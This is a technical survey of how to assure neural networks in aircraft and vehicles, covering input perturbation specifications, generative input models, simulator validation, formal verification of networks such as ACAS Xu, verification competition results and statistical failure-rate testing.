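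For camera images, engineers can use what ISO/IEC calls "proxy specifications", in which a change that a verifier can handle stands in for a change in the environment. An engineer starts from one image $x_0$ and chooses a perturbation set around it. The commonest choice is a pixel ball, which allows each pixel to change by at most a fixed amount $\varepsilon$:

$$B_\varepsilon(x_0) = \{\,x : |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } i\,\}$$

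This is a reasonable proxy for sensor noise, which affects each pixel separately, but a poor one for changes in light. For example, an image might have only two pixels, dark tarmac at grey level 100 and a painted line at 150. If a change in light shifts both by the same amount $b$, up to 25 levels either way, the possible images are $(100+b,\ 150+b)$. They lie on a straight line from (75, 125) to (125, 175), and there are 51 of them if grey levels are whole numbers.

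The smallest pixel ball around the original that contains this line of brightness changes has $\varepsilon = 25$ and is a square of $51^2 = 2{,}601$ images. At one corner, (125, 125), the painted line has vanished. No detector could pass a check over the whole square, because it would have to find a line in a uniformly grey picture. Changing only the brightness always leaves the two pixels 50 levels apart. With 128 pixels there are still 51 brightness changes, but the ball contains $51^{128}$ images, about $3.7 \times 10^{218}$.

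The better proxy is the formula itself. If the engineer puts "add $b$ to every pixel" in front of the network, as CAISAR does with normalisation, the combined network has a single input $b$, which ranges from −25 to 25. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) specifies brightness by such ranges, from 80–120% of the original up to 50–150%, and treats vertical motion blur similarly. These percentages are relative to an existing image, whereas an ODD would more naturally limit the height of the sun or the illumination in lux. Converting those limits into percentages requires measurements with the actual camera, whose automatic exposure may cancel much of the change.

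Camera movement also has a formula if the scene is flat. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, use the standard relation between two views of a plane:

$$H = K\left(R - \tfrac{1}{d}\,t\,n^{\top}\right)K^{-1}$$

Here $K$ describes the camera, $R$ and $t$ are its rotation and shift, and $n$ and $d$ give the orientation and distance of the plane. The inverse of $H$ maps each pixel of the new view to its source in the original photograph, and interpolation between neighbouring pixels gives its value. For a range of angles or shifts, the method computes upper and lower bounds on every pixel as functions of the angle or shift. The verifier can therefore account for how the pixels change together, which a pixel ball does not capture.

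The assumption of flatness is reasonable for a runway but not for the hangars beside it. When the camera only rotates, $t$ is zero and the formula holds for any scene. However, the formula can't supply the parts of the new view that were outside the original photograph, so the engineer has to fill them in. On one image benchmark with turns of up to 2.5 degrees, Durand and colleagues could certify 34% of images when they filled the missing parts with black and 42% when they used a reflection of the image's edge.

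They also tried the method on a network that judges whether a runway is visible. The method certified only 16% of the test images for shifts of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. An uncertified image isn't necessarily a failure, since the analysis can be inconclusive, and the network hadn't been trained for robustness. But an aircraft approaching at 70 m/s covers 10 cm in about 1.4 milliseconds, so even certifying every image for these shifts would have covered only a tiny part of an approach.

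More elaborate scenes need more complicated formulas. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) splits a picture into objects, moves each by its own geometric rule and puts the picture back together. The resulting bounds are guaranteed to contain every reachable state. Its test scenes are simple drawings, such as a pole balancing on a cart. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) considers geometric camera models inapplicable to complex scenes and replaces the camera with a learned generator.

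### Learned generators for conditions without a formula

Fog scatters light differently at every depth, and wet tarmac reflects whatever is above it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that a few simple equations often cannot describe such changes in an image. One can instead train a second network to generate the images and analyse it together with the network being verified.

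Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) did this in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* for a small aircraft that taxis along a runway using a camera on its wing. They collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator, reduced them to 8 by 16 pixels and trained a generator on them. Its inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two extra numbers, called latent variables, that stand for $u$. Here $u$ is mainly the aircraft's distance along the runway, which determines whether a dash of the centreline is in view. The generator and the controller are joined end to end to form one network with four bounded inputs. $X$ is then the set of images that the generator can produce.

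The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues therefore measure how far each training image is from the nearest of these, and call the share within a chosen distance the generator's recall. One of their candidate generators seemed to draw only the stretches of runway between the dashes, so a proof using it could have been mathematically sound but missed the views with a dash in the middle.

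Even high recall would be evidence only that the generator covers its training images, which show a 200-metre stretch of one runway in a simulator. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work.

The latent variables also have no physical meaning. The generator produced strange artefacts near the ends of their range, so Katz and colleagues cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8. This removed 36% of the possible latent values and hardly changed recall, but nobody can say which runway conditions, if any, it excluded. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) attributes the difficulty to mismatched goals, since latent variables are meant to make generated images diverse, while a verifier needs a tight, physically grounded set. A deterministic generator, which produces exactly one image for each state, is easier to analyse but leaves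 out $u$.

Akinwande and colleagues keep the variation and give each latent variable a physical meaning, so that a range of latent values corresponds to a range of conditions such as lighting. In effect, they move factors from $U$ to $C$. Their generators' output is also closer to the images being imitated. On a structural similarity scale where identical images score 1, their generator for colour driving scenes scored 0.823 on images held back from training, while an earlier generator with about 130 times as many parameters scored 0.489. For the taxiing aircraft, the scores were 0.904 and 0.849.

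These are averages, but containment must hold for every image. An engineer could surround each generated image with a pixel ball wide enough to cover the generator's largest error. But without a formula for the camera, that error can only be estimated from samples, so the proof would rest on a statistical premise. A wide ball would also bring back the impossible images. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates their generator to a camera, and they trained and tested it on simulated images. Even a generator that copied the simulator perfectly would not show how well the simulator matches real roads.

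### Validating simulators and generators

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) uses "reality gap" for any difference between a simulated artefact, behaviour or observation and its real counterpart. The gap can affect just one part of an experiment. When a test track uses artificial rain, for example, the water and the sensor are real, and only the weather is imitated.

The actual intensity of artificial rain can differ considerably from the facility's setting. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements at CARISSMA, a German test facility, where settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h produced averages of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h. If an ODD permits rain up to 50 mm/h, a test at the 50 mm/h setting reaches only 62% of that limit on average. Even a correct average would not be enough, because rain of the same average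 intensity can have different drop sizes and fall unevenly over the track. Xia and colleagues describe lidar tests in which returns from a target fell as the rain increased but partly recovered at 120 mm/h, probably because the facility had changed its nozzles.

Their remedy is to evaluate the sensor's viewing path. They measured drop sizes and speeds at 45 points in a small rain field, compared these with about 10,000 samples of real rain, and checked the lidar's response against recordings made in real rain. One of the two best paths was equivalent to 11.54 ± 0.31 mm/h of real rain. A tester can compare that figure with a limit in the ODD, although it applies only to one path in one installation.

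Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, argue that synthetic images need a stronger check than whether the model gives the same output on a real scene and its synthetic copy, because the model may reach that output from different evidence. For example, a steering network might follow the lane markings in the real image and an artefact in the sky in the copy. To test for this, they search for a small change to each image that shifts the output by a set amount, record where the change falls, and compare the two maps.

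Safaei and colleagues applied the test to ten image generators and three driving networks. Similarity in appearance or output was at best weakly and inconsistently related to similarity in the maps. They concede that the maps are noisy and depend on the search settings, and they offer the method as a diagnostic, not a certificate. Using it to tune the generators showed no advantage in their comparison. Still, the weak relation is a good reason not to treat matching outputs on a few hundred pairs as validation for the rest of the ODD.

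How closely a simulator must match reality depends on its use. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes a correlation coefficient that measures whether systems that perform better in simulation also perform better in reality. A high correlation helps a team choose between two detectors, but it isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, because a simulator that halved every detector's failure rate would still have a perfect correlation. A proof requires the set of model inputs to contain the real ones, which no correlation can establish. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, likewise said that a simulator adequate for testing a vehicle's planning may be unsuitable for testing its perception. The study concludes that new simulation techniques can reduce the gap between simulation and reality but cannot yet remove it.

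### The objection to human-centred operating domains

All these methods start from conditions that people have described. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper for the SAFECOMP 2024 computer safety conference, Ryan and McDermid argue that relying too heavily on such descriptions is unsafe.

Ryan and McDermid accept that the practice works for conventional systems. Engineers can build a physical part for a stated range of conditions, such as temperature, and a simple sensor can detect when conditions leave that range. A human operator also understands the environment in broadly the same way as the designers and can act when something is wrong. Ryan and McDermid think neither reason holds for an autonomous system with a learned model. The model's operating domain consists of arrays of numbers, which they consider fundamentally different from the human description.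 In their view, a tighter ODD, more edge cases and more training data will "plug a few more holes" at best, and may give engineers false confidence.

Their examples are an object detector that labelled street art as a bus and the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. They propose that engineers use the human description to design the model, then examine the trained model to find its actual operating domain, and direct safety measures at the gaps between the two.

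A defender of the ODD can accept the difference in kind, since an input map exists to connect conditions to arrays. Harm happens in the world, so a requirement has to mention runways and pedestrians. An array of pixels also has no correct label until somebody says what scene it shows, so nobody can identify the inputs on which a model works without using human descriptions. Ryan and McDermid partly concede this, saying that the results of interrogation would need translating into an approximation of the real world and that they are unsure how feasible their approach is. The objection is also weak for VCAS, whose inputs are physical quantities, and a designer could have listed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle as a condition.

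The warning about false confidence still holds despite this reply, at least for cameras and similar sensors. Even a precise description of $C$ cannot by itself show that $X$ contains the resulting images. For example, hardly anyone writing an ODD would count a 10 cm shift of the camera as a new condition, yet Durand and colleagues could certify the runway classifier against that shift for only 16% of images. Ryan and McDermid are also right that the conditions that are difficult for people, such as fog, aren't necessarily the ones that are difficult for a model.

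The paper's suggestion that a more detailed ODD may not be worth the effort is harder to accept. It gives two illustrations but doesn't measure the effort or the benefits, and once a factor is in the ODD, someone can bound, simulate or monitor it. Interrogating the model seems more useful for finding factors that belong in the ODD. For example, if it showed that the runway detector fails when tyre marks cover the threshold, the developers could add tyre marks to the list of attributes.

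## Formal proof over a bounded domain

Once engineers have a bounded set of inputs $X$ and a requirement on the output, they can give both to a verifier along with the trained network. The verifier searches $X$ for an input that breaks the requirement. If it finds such a counterexample, anyone can confirm the failure by running the network on it. If it establishes that no such input exists, it has proved that the requirement holds for every input in $X$, including those nobody tested. If it runs out of time or its approximations are too coarse, the result is inconclusive.

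### How the algorithms work

Most of the networks in this research alternate weighted sums with a simple function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(0, t)$$

A unit is active when $t$ is positive, and passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. If someone fixed the state of every unit, the network would reduce to linear equations, which standard solvers handle quickly. The difficulty is the number of combinations: 300 units have $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, show that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every network. (The first author is Guy Katz, not the Katz of the taxiing study.)

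Their program, Reluplex, is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which combines logical case-splitting with arithmetic. It represents each unit's input and output as two separate variables, which can violate the ReLU rule at first. It then repeatedly picks a variable outside its bounds, or a pair that violates the ReLU rule, and adjusts it, which may cause another violation. If the values come to satisfy every constraint, they describe a counterexample. Reluplex splits the problem into an active and an inactive case for a unit only after repairing that unit five times. Each split tightens the bounds on other units, and splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to resolve the rest. If every case ends in a contradiction, the requirement holds.

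A mixed-integer program expresses the same choice with a variable $z$ that must be 0 or 1. If the value $t$ going into a unit lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, its output $y$ satisfies

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge t, \qquad y \le uz, \qquad y \le t - l(1-z).$$

These inequalities force $y = t$ when $z = 1$ and $y = 0$ when $z = 0$. An optimiser can then look for the network's largest possible output. It first lets $z$ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easier to solve and gives an upper limit on the output. It branches on $z$ only if that limit is too high to show that the network meets the requirement.

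Abstract interpretation passes the whole set of inputs through the network at once. The exact set soon becomes too complicated, so at each layer the verifier replaces it with a simpler shape that contains it, such as an interval for each unit. The final shape contains every possible output and usually some impossible ones. If the whole shape meets the requirement, so does the network. If not, the violation may come only from the impossible outputs, so the result is inconclusive.

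A network with one input and two units is enough to show this:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

The requirement is $y \le 1.5$. Each unit outputs something between 0 and 1, so interval bounds give a $y$ of at most 2, which is too loose to settle the requirement. An output of 2 would need $x$ to be 1 and −1 at the same time, but interval bounds don't account for both units depending on the same $x$. Splitting the domain at 0 solves this. When $x$ is between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second at most 1. When $x$ is between 0 and 1, it is the other way round. In both halves $y$ is at most 1, which proves the requirement for the whole domain.

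The verifier could also have bounded each unit by a straight line instead of a number. On this domain, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ never exceeds $(1+x)/2$, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ never exceeds $(1-x)/2$. Adding these bounds cancels $x$ and gives $y \le 1$ without splitting. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on an annual contest between verifiers, the best tools combine such linear bounds with splitting and run on graphics processors. No tool could prove $y \le 0.8$, because $x = 1$ gives $y = 1$.

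Reachability analysis computes a set that contains everything the network can output. If the network controls a moving system, the analysis applies the equations of motion to that set to find where the system could be a moment later, and repeats. The overestimate from each step carries into the next, so a set that starts out tight can become too loose to be useful after enough steps.

### How a stated dependency removes a counterexample

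Tighter bounds do not help if the counterexample is real. Take a network with two inputs and one unit:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a), \qquad 0 \le a \le 1, \quad 0 \le b \le 1$$

The requirement $y = 0$ fails at $a = 0$, $b = 1$, where $y = 1$. Suppose the ODD also states that $b$ never exceeds $a$. Then $b - a$ is never positive, so $y$ is 0 everywhere in the ODD and the same network meets the requirement. The counterexample was correct for the square of all pairs $(a, b)$, but it lies outside the ODD, like the runway 8 km away in 5 km visibility.

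The dependency helps only if the verifier can use it. The smallest box around the permitted triangle is the whole original square, so a tool that accepts only a range for each input will keep returning the same counterexample. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the standard file format for such queries, lacked linear constraints of this kind, which Ladner and colleagues give as one reason for version 2.0, released in 2026. An older workaround is to add a connection that copies $b - a$ to a second output and to define a failure as $y > 0$ and $b - a \le 0$.

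The engineer can also cover the triangle with small boxes. In a 10 by 10 grid, 45 boxes lie above the diagonal and can be left out. The 10 boxes that straddle the diagonal still contain points where $b$ exceeds $a$ by up to 0.1, so the verifier could prove $y \le 0.1$ but not $y = 0$.

### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

The main test of Reluplex was on a prototype of ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's original decision table takes up more than 2 GB, but 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 MB can replace it. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds), six hidden layers with 300 ReLU units in total, and five outputs. The outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system selects the option with the lowest score. Pagetti (2023) notes that the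 ODD consists of predefined ranges for these inputs.

Developers had already run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient, because the networks accept a continuous range of inputs and a fault could lie between the simulated ones. They checked ten properties, with these results:

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
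| 1. Distant, slow intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2. Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | All proved | 11 hours |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in one region | 1 each | All proved | 89 hours |
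| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a disagreement with the original table that had already appeared in simulation, and the remedy was to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 led to no repair because the mistake was in the requirement. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can score worst even when the intruder is far away, and the team judged this acceptable.

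Reluplex took much longer to verify larger regions. Around one test point, it proved in 6 seconds that the advisory stays the same if each input changes by up to 0.01, but it needed about four hours for changes of up to 0.1. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove global robustness by placing two copies of a network side by side and checking whether nearby inputs always lead to nearby scores. This doubles the number of units and removes the restriction to a small region, and it worked only on small networks.

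These run times are now out of date. In the 2026 competition, three tools decided all 186 queries that the organisers built from the ten properties, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Reluplex had needed an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove property 1 on the networks where it succeeded. PyRAT needed less than 3 seconds for each of the first 45 queries in the competition's table, which appear to test the same property, judging by their number and results. Some of that gain comes from better hardware. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a verification framework that applies Reluplex's approach to convolutional networks, the usual type for images.

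### Proofs about whole encounters

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) regard properties like these as sanity checks. Each concerns a single decision, so a network could satisfy them all and still cause two aircraft to collide by changing its advice every second. To rule this out, the analysis has to include how the aircraft move.

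Two open-source systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, do the same jobs as the VCAS and HCAS networks described earlier. VerticalCAS has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network has three inputs (relative altitude, the aircraft's own vertical rate and the time until horizontal separation is lost) and five hidden layers of 25 units. The networks reduce 1.22 GB of tables to 103 KB and give the same advisory as the tables 94.9% of the time, so a safety argument for the tables would not automatically apply to the networks.

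The analysis divides the input space into 653,600 small boxes, or cells. A verifier called Reluval determines which advisories each network can give anywhere in each cell, which took 52.5 million queries and 5.5 hours of processor time. Starting from every cell with 40 seconds left, the algorithm assumes that any of those advisories may occur, works out where the aircraft could be one second later, and marks every cell that overlaps this region as reachable. At each step it also adds the cells at the top and bottom of the altitude range, in case an intruder appears from above or below. It stops if it reaches a near midair collision, defined as less than 100 ft of vertical and 500 ft of horizontal separation, or if the set of reachable cells no longer changes. In the second case the aircraft are safe for all future time, because another step would only produce the same cells.

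The result depends on how pilots respond. In the strictest version, they follow each advisory to climb or descend with exactly one acceleration, and accelerate by at most 3 ft/s² when clear of conflict. The aircraft are then at least 390 ft apart vertically when horizontal separation is lost. Julian and Kochenderfer widened the permitted accelerations step by step:

| Extra acceleration allowed, either way | Guaranteed vertical separation when horizontal separation is lost | Proved safe |
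|---|---|---|
| 0 ft/s² | 390 ft | Yes |
| 2 ft/s² | 215 ft | Yes |
| 4 ft/s² | 113 ft | Yes |
| 5 ft/s² | 101 ft | Yes |
| 6 ft/s² | 12 ft | No |

The last row does not show that a collision can happen, since the cells overestimate where the aircraft could be. But the row above it passes by only one foot, and its proof covers accelerations of at most 8 ft/s² when clear of conflict, whereas the model used to design the advisories allows 10.7 ft/s². The proof also covers relative altitudes only up to 3,000 ft, while the tables extend to 8,000 ft, and it assumes that the intruder flies level. A developer who wants to rely on the proof has to include all of these operating conditions in the ODD.

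If pilots may respond up to three seconds late, many near collisions become reachable, because the network reverses its advice when the pilot seems to ignore it. A conventional logic rule around the network that blocks a second reversal restored the proof without retraining.

HorizontalCAS, which advises turns, was much harder to verify. Its 40 networks also have three inputs and five layers of 25 units, but the analysis took 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time. The basic proof guarantees a separation of 1,046 ft if the aircraft fly at 200 and 185 ft/s and the intruder never turns. With small deviations in turn rate, the proof no longer held. After retraining the networks to alert more readily, Julian and Kochenderfer could allow deviations of 0.2 degrees per second, but the design model had intruders turning at up to 1 degree per second. They found no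 proof for two aircraft at equal speed.

They also found none when the measured position of the intruder could be off by up to 5% of its distance. The queries took about a hundred times as long, and many cells allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn, so the advice could in principle alternate until the aircraft met. The PYCASX specification sets GPS error to zero, and this may not be a harmless simplification, because the proof for HorizontalCAS depends on a similar one.

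An engineer can also design around the undecided cases. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) explores how to compress the ACAS Xu table into networks while preserving safety. Its hybrid design backs up the networks with a conventional component called a safety net, which Pagetti describes as taking over where the networks do not reproduce the table well. If the verifier cannot show agreement in a cell, the developers can keep the original table entries for that cell and continue the project, but those entries use some of the memory that the networks were meant to save.

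Other researchers have since continued in both directions. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) cites several more closed-loop analyses of collision avoidance networks. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* applies assurance-case patterns to ACAS Xu. These patterns are templates for using evidence to argue that a system meets the objectives of the planned SAE and EUROCAE standard.

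### A bearing-life estimator

A maintenance system is a harder case than collision avoidance. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, an April 2023 report by EASA and Collins Aerospace, applies formal methods to a deep learning model that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground.

EASA concluded that formal methods can be used to assess stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour, all of which are among the objectives of its concept paper. It also concluded that the tools need further development, especially for models with many inputs.

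Collins Aerospace has contributed three remaining-life networks to VNN-COMP as well, and these show what such properties look like. (The description in the competition report cites ForMuLA but doesn't identify the networks with the ForMuLA estimator.) Each network receives 400 to 800 numbers, which are sensor readings over a window of time, and returns one estimate. Collins defined three types of property:

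| Property | Inputs covered | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | A test point, with 2 to 16 of its inputs changed by 5–40% | The estimate changes little |
| Monotonicity | A test point, shifted by 5–20% | The estimate moves only in the expected direction |
| If-then | Stated ranges for the inputs | The estimate stays in an expected range |

In ISO/IEC terminology, the robustness property here is stability. Monotonicity might mean, for example, that stronger vibration never lengthens a bearing's estimated life, $f(x)$. If $x'$ is the same recording as $x$ with more vibration, the requirement is $f(x') \le f(x)$. An engineer can require this without knowing how long any particular bearing will last, which is useful when its actual life becomes known only years later.

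Only the if-then properties have the form of an ODD, because an engineer can take the input ranges from a specification. The others start from random points in the test data. Their percentages could also come from an ODD, for example from the stated accuracy of a vibration sensor, but Collins varied them over a range to generate benchmark queries.

Seven tools decided all 62 queries, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. That is encouraging for a network with hundreds of inputs, although each robustness query changes at most 16 of them. The random choice of test points is also a limitation. Cofer (2023), in slides presenting ForMuLA, describes robustness as how the system responds near the boundary of the ODD, similar to tests with abnormal inputs for conventional avionics software. Random points will rarely be near that boundary, so somebody has to choose points there deliberately.

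### What current verifiers can decide

VNN-COMP has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports on 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools, 30 benchmarks and 3,618 queries. The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%.

An engineer shouldn't expect the same rate on a new network. The people who propose benchmarks often simplify the networks first, for example by replacing most of an object detector with a much smaller network, and the tool developers can tune their settings. The results for individual benchmarks are more informative:

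| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Decided by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Taxiing controller joined to an image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 60 |
| Image generators for a car camera | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 20 |
| Remaining-life estimators | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 62 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 |
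| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |
| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 36 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The ones tested were deliberately kept shallow and narrow, and their properties allowed each pixel value to change by only 1/255 of its range, or one grey level. For the traffic signs, the tools found counterexamples for 36 queries and proved no properties.

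Verification is much easier with few inputs, because the verifier can split each input range. Nine tools decided every query about the taxiing controller described earlier, a practical benefit of a good input map.

Training a network to be easy to verify helps, but not enough. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six image classifiers with a method designed for this and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. In total 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out, and for one network the share was 14%. On a sample of 60 queries from these networks, weighted towards the difficult ones, the best tool in the competition decided 38. (For larger image models, researchers often turn to randomized smoothing, whose guarantee is statistical.)

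With language, the region a tool checks may also differ from the set of sentences a user might write. In one benchmark, a language model turns sentences into points in a 30-dimensional space, and a small network classifies the points. Each query covers a box around the points for several rewordings of one sentence. Two tools decided all 1,080 queries and found counterexamples to 662. But a counterexample is a point in the box and may not correspond to any sentence. The box may also leave out rewordings that a user might choose.

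### Verifier bugs and rounding errors

The reliability of a proof depends on the program that produces it. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Their totals ranged from 1 for α,β-CROWN to 955 for Agate, with 94 for NeuralSAT. Agate was an early version, and its developer traced the invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. PyRAT and Vibecheck had none. Vibecheck came second overall, and two researchers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

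The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they can detect a wrong proof only if someone else finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries and received full marks, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT may be better at this task, but some of its proofs may also be wrong, since it gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. The benchmark's proposers caution that it may fail to reveal unsound tools because they removed most images with known counterexamples.

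Two benchmarks address this with queries whose answers are known or partly known in advance. One consists of logic puzzles with known solutions, translated into networks. The tool SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers out of 100 on it. The other contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. On that benchmark, NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers and α,β-CROWN gave one.

An engineer also has to check what "proved" means for a given tool. SobolBox reports that a property holds if sampling and optimisation find no violation, and its developer describes these results as unsound. NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Such results can be useful, but they should be classed with statistical evidence rather than formal proof.

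Rounding can affect a verifier's result even if its algorithm is correct. Most verifiers treat calculations as exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. Reluplex measured its accumulated error after every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded $10^{-6}$. Katz and colleagues said this increased confidence but did not guarantee soundness. PyRAT's developers claim that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

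Until 2026 the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be right under the rules. A counterexample must now respect the input limits exactly. If its output violates the requirement only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof.

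Tools can still disagree on borderline cases. In a benchmark on adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN decided all 50 queries and found 16 counterexamples, while PyRAT and Vibecheck each found 17. α,β-CROWN must therefore have verified at least one query for which another tool found a counterexample, yet no tool lost points for the disagreement. The tolerance rule probably explains this. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the software version makes such cases reproducible but cannot settle them for every implementation.

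For an aircraft, the proof must hold for the onboard implementation, whose processor may round differently from the computer that ran the verifier. It is sensible to prove a slightly stronger requirement than necessary, with a margin larger than any plausible rounding error. Running two independently written verifiers helps guard against bugs in the verifiers themselves. In the longer term, the organisers want to require each tool to output its proof in a form that a separate, simpler program can check.

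### Why local proofs on test images do not cover the ODD

Most available proofs for camera images are local. Suppose engineers take 10,000 test images of runways and prove for each that the detector's output stays stable when no pixel changes by more than one grey level. Together, these proofs still leave almost all of the ODD uncovered.

In the next frame of the video, the edge of a painted line may have moved by one pixel, so a pixel that showed tarmac at grey level 100 now shows paint at 150. That change is 50 times the limit of one grey level in the proof, so the proof for the old frame does not cover the new one. Another of the 10,000 proofs would cover it only if its test image matched the new frame to within one grey level at every pixel.

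Local proofs together establish a property over the whole domain when their regions cover it. The VerticalCAS analysis consists of one local result per cell, and the cells cover the input space without gaps. This is possible because there are only three inputs. Dividing each input into 10 segments gives 1,000 cells for three inputs, 100,000 for five, and $10^{3072}$ for an image with 3,072 values.

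Engineers can try to cover the attributes instead of the pixels. The MetaRoom benchmark does this for a camera in a room, with queries that cover movements of, for example, 0.01 mm in either direction. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 queries and found counterexamples to six. Covering 10 cm along one axis would take 5,000 queries of that size, and covering a cube with 10 cm sides would take 125 billion, for one room and without any rotation. Larger steps would reduce the number of queries but make each one harder to prove.

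Local proofs support claims only about the images tested, however many there are. One of Kaulen's classifiers labels 83.5% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% are both correct and stable. Even if it had proved this for all of them, a claim about the next image from the camera would need a statistical argument.

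## Statistical estimates of failure rates in the operating domain

Engineers can estimate how often a component fails even when nobody can prove that it handles every image in its ODD. They draw inputs at random from the conditions of use, count the failures, and work out which failure rates are compatible with that count.

### The sample size for a failure-free test

The calculation is simplest when the test ends without a single failure. If a model fails on a share $p$ of inputs, it passes one random input with probability $1-p$ and $n$ independent ones with probability $(1-p)^n$. The engineer chooses $n$ so that a model this bad would have at most a small chance $a$ of passing:

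$$(1-p)^n \le a \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln a}{\ln(1-p)}$$

The inequality reverses because $\ln(1-p)$ is negative. For $p = 0.0001$ and $a = 0.05$, $n$ is 29,956. If the runway detector handles that many images without a failure, its makers can exclude a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or more with 95% confidence.

The 95% confidence level means that a detector that fails on 1 in 10,000 images would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this detector is good enough, which also depends on how likely that was before the test.

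Since $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3, $n$ is roughly $3/p$. A failure rate ten times lower therefore needs ten times as many samples, whereas raising the confidence from 95% to 99% needs only 54% more. (With kilometres in place of images, the same formula gives the distance a vehicle has to drive without a failure.)

The formula assumes that the samples are independent, correctly labeled, and drawn from the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of conditions the system meets in use.

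Video frames are often not independent samples, because a detector that is correct on one frame will usually be correct on the next. A camera that records 30 images per second produces 1,800 during a one-minute approach, so 29,956 images could come from just 17 approaches and would provide much less evidence than 29,956 independent trials. The cautious choice is to count each approach as one sample and any error during it as a failure.

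Label errors are most harmful when they match the detector's errors, because the test then misses a real failure. When only the label is wrong, the test records a false failure, which somebody will investigate. If the labels reveal only 80% of real failures, the test measures a failure rate of $0.8p$, and the required number of failure-free images rises to 37,446.

Repeated testing also weakens the result. If a team retrains the detector after each failed test and tests it again on fresh images, there is up to a 40% chance that at least one of ten versions will pass, even if all ten are too unreliable.

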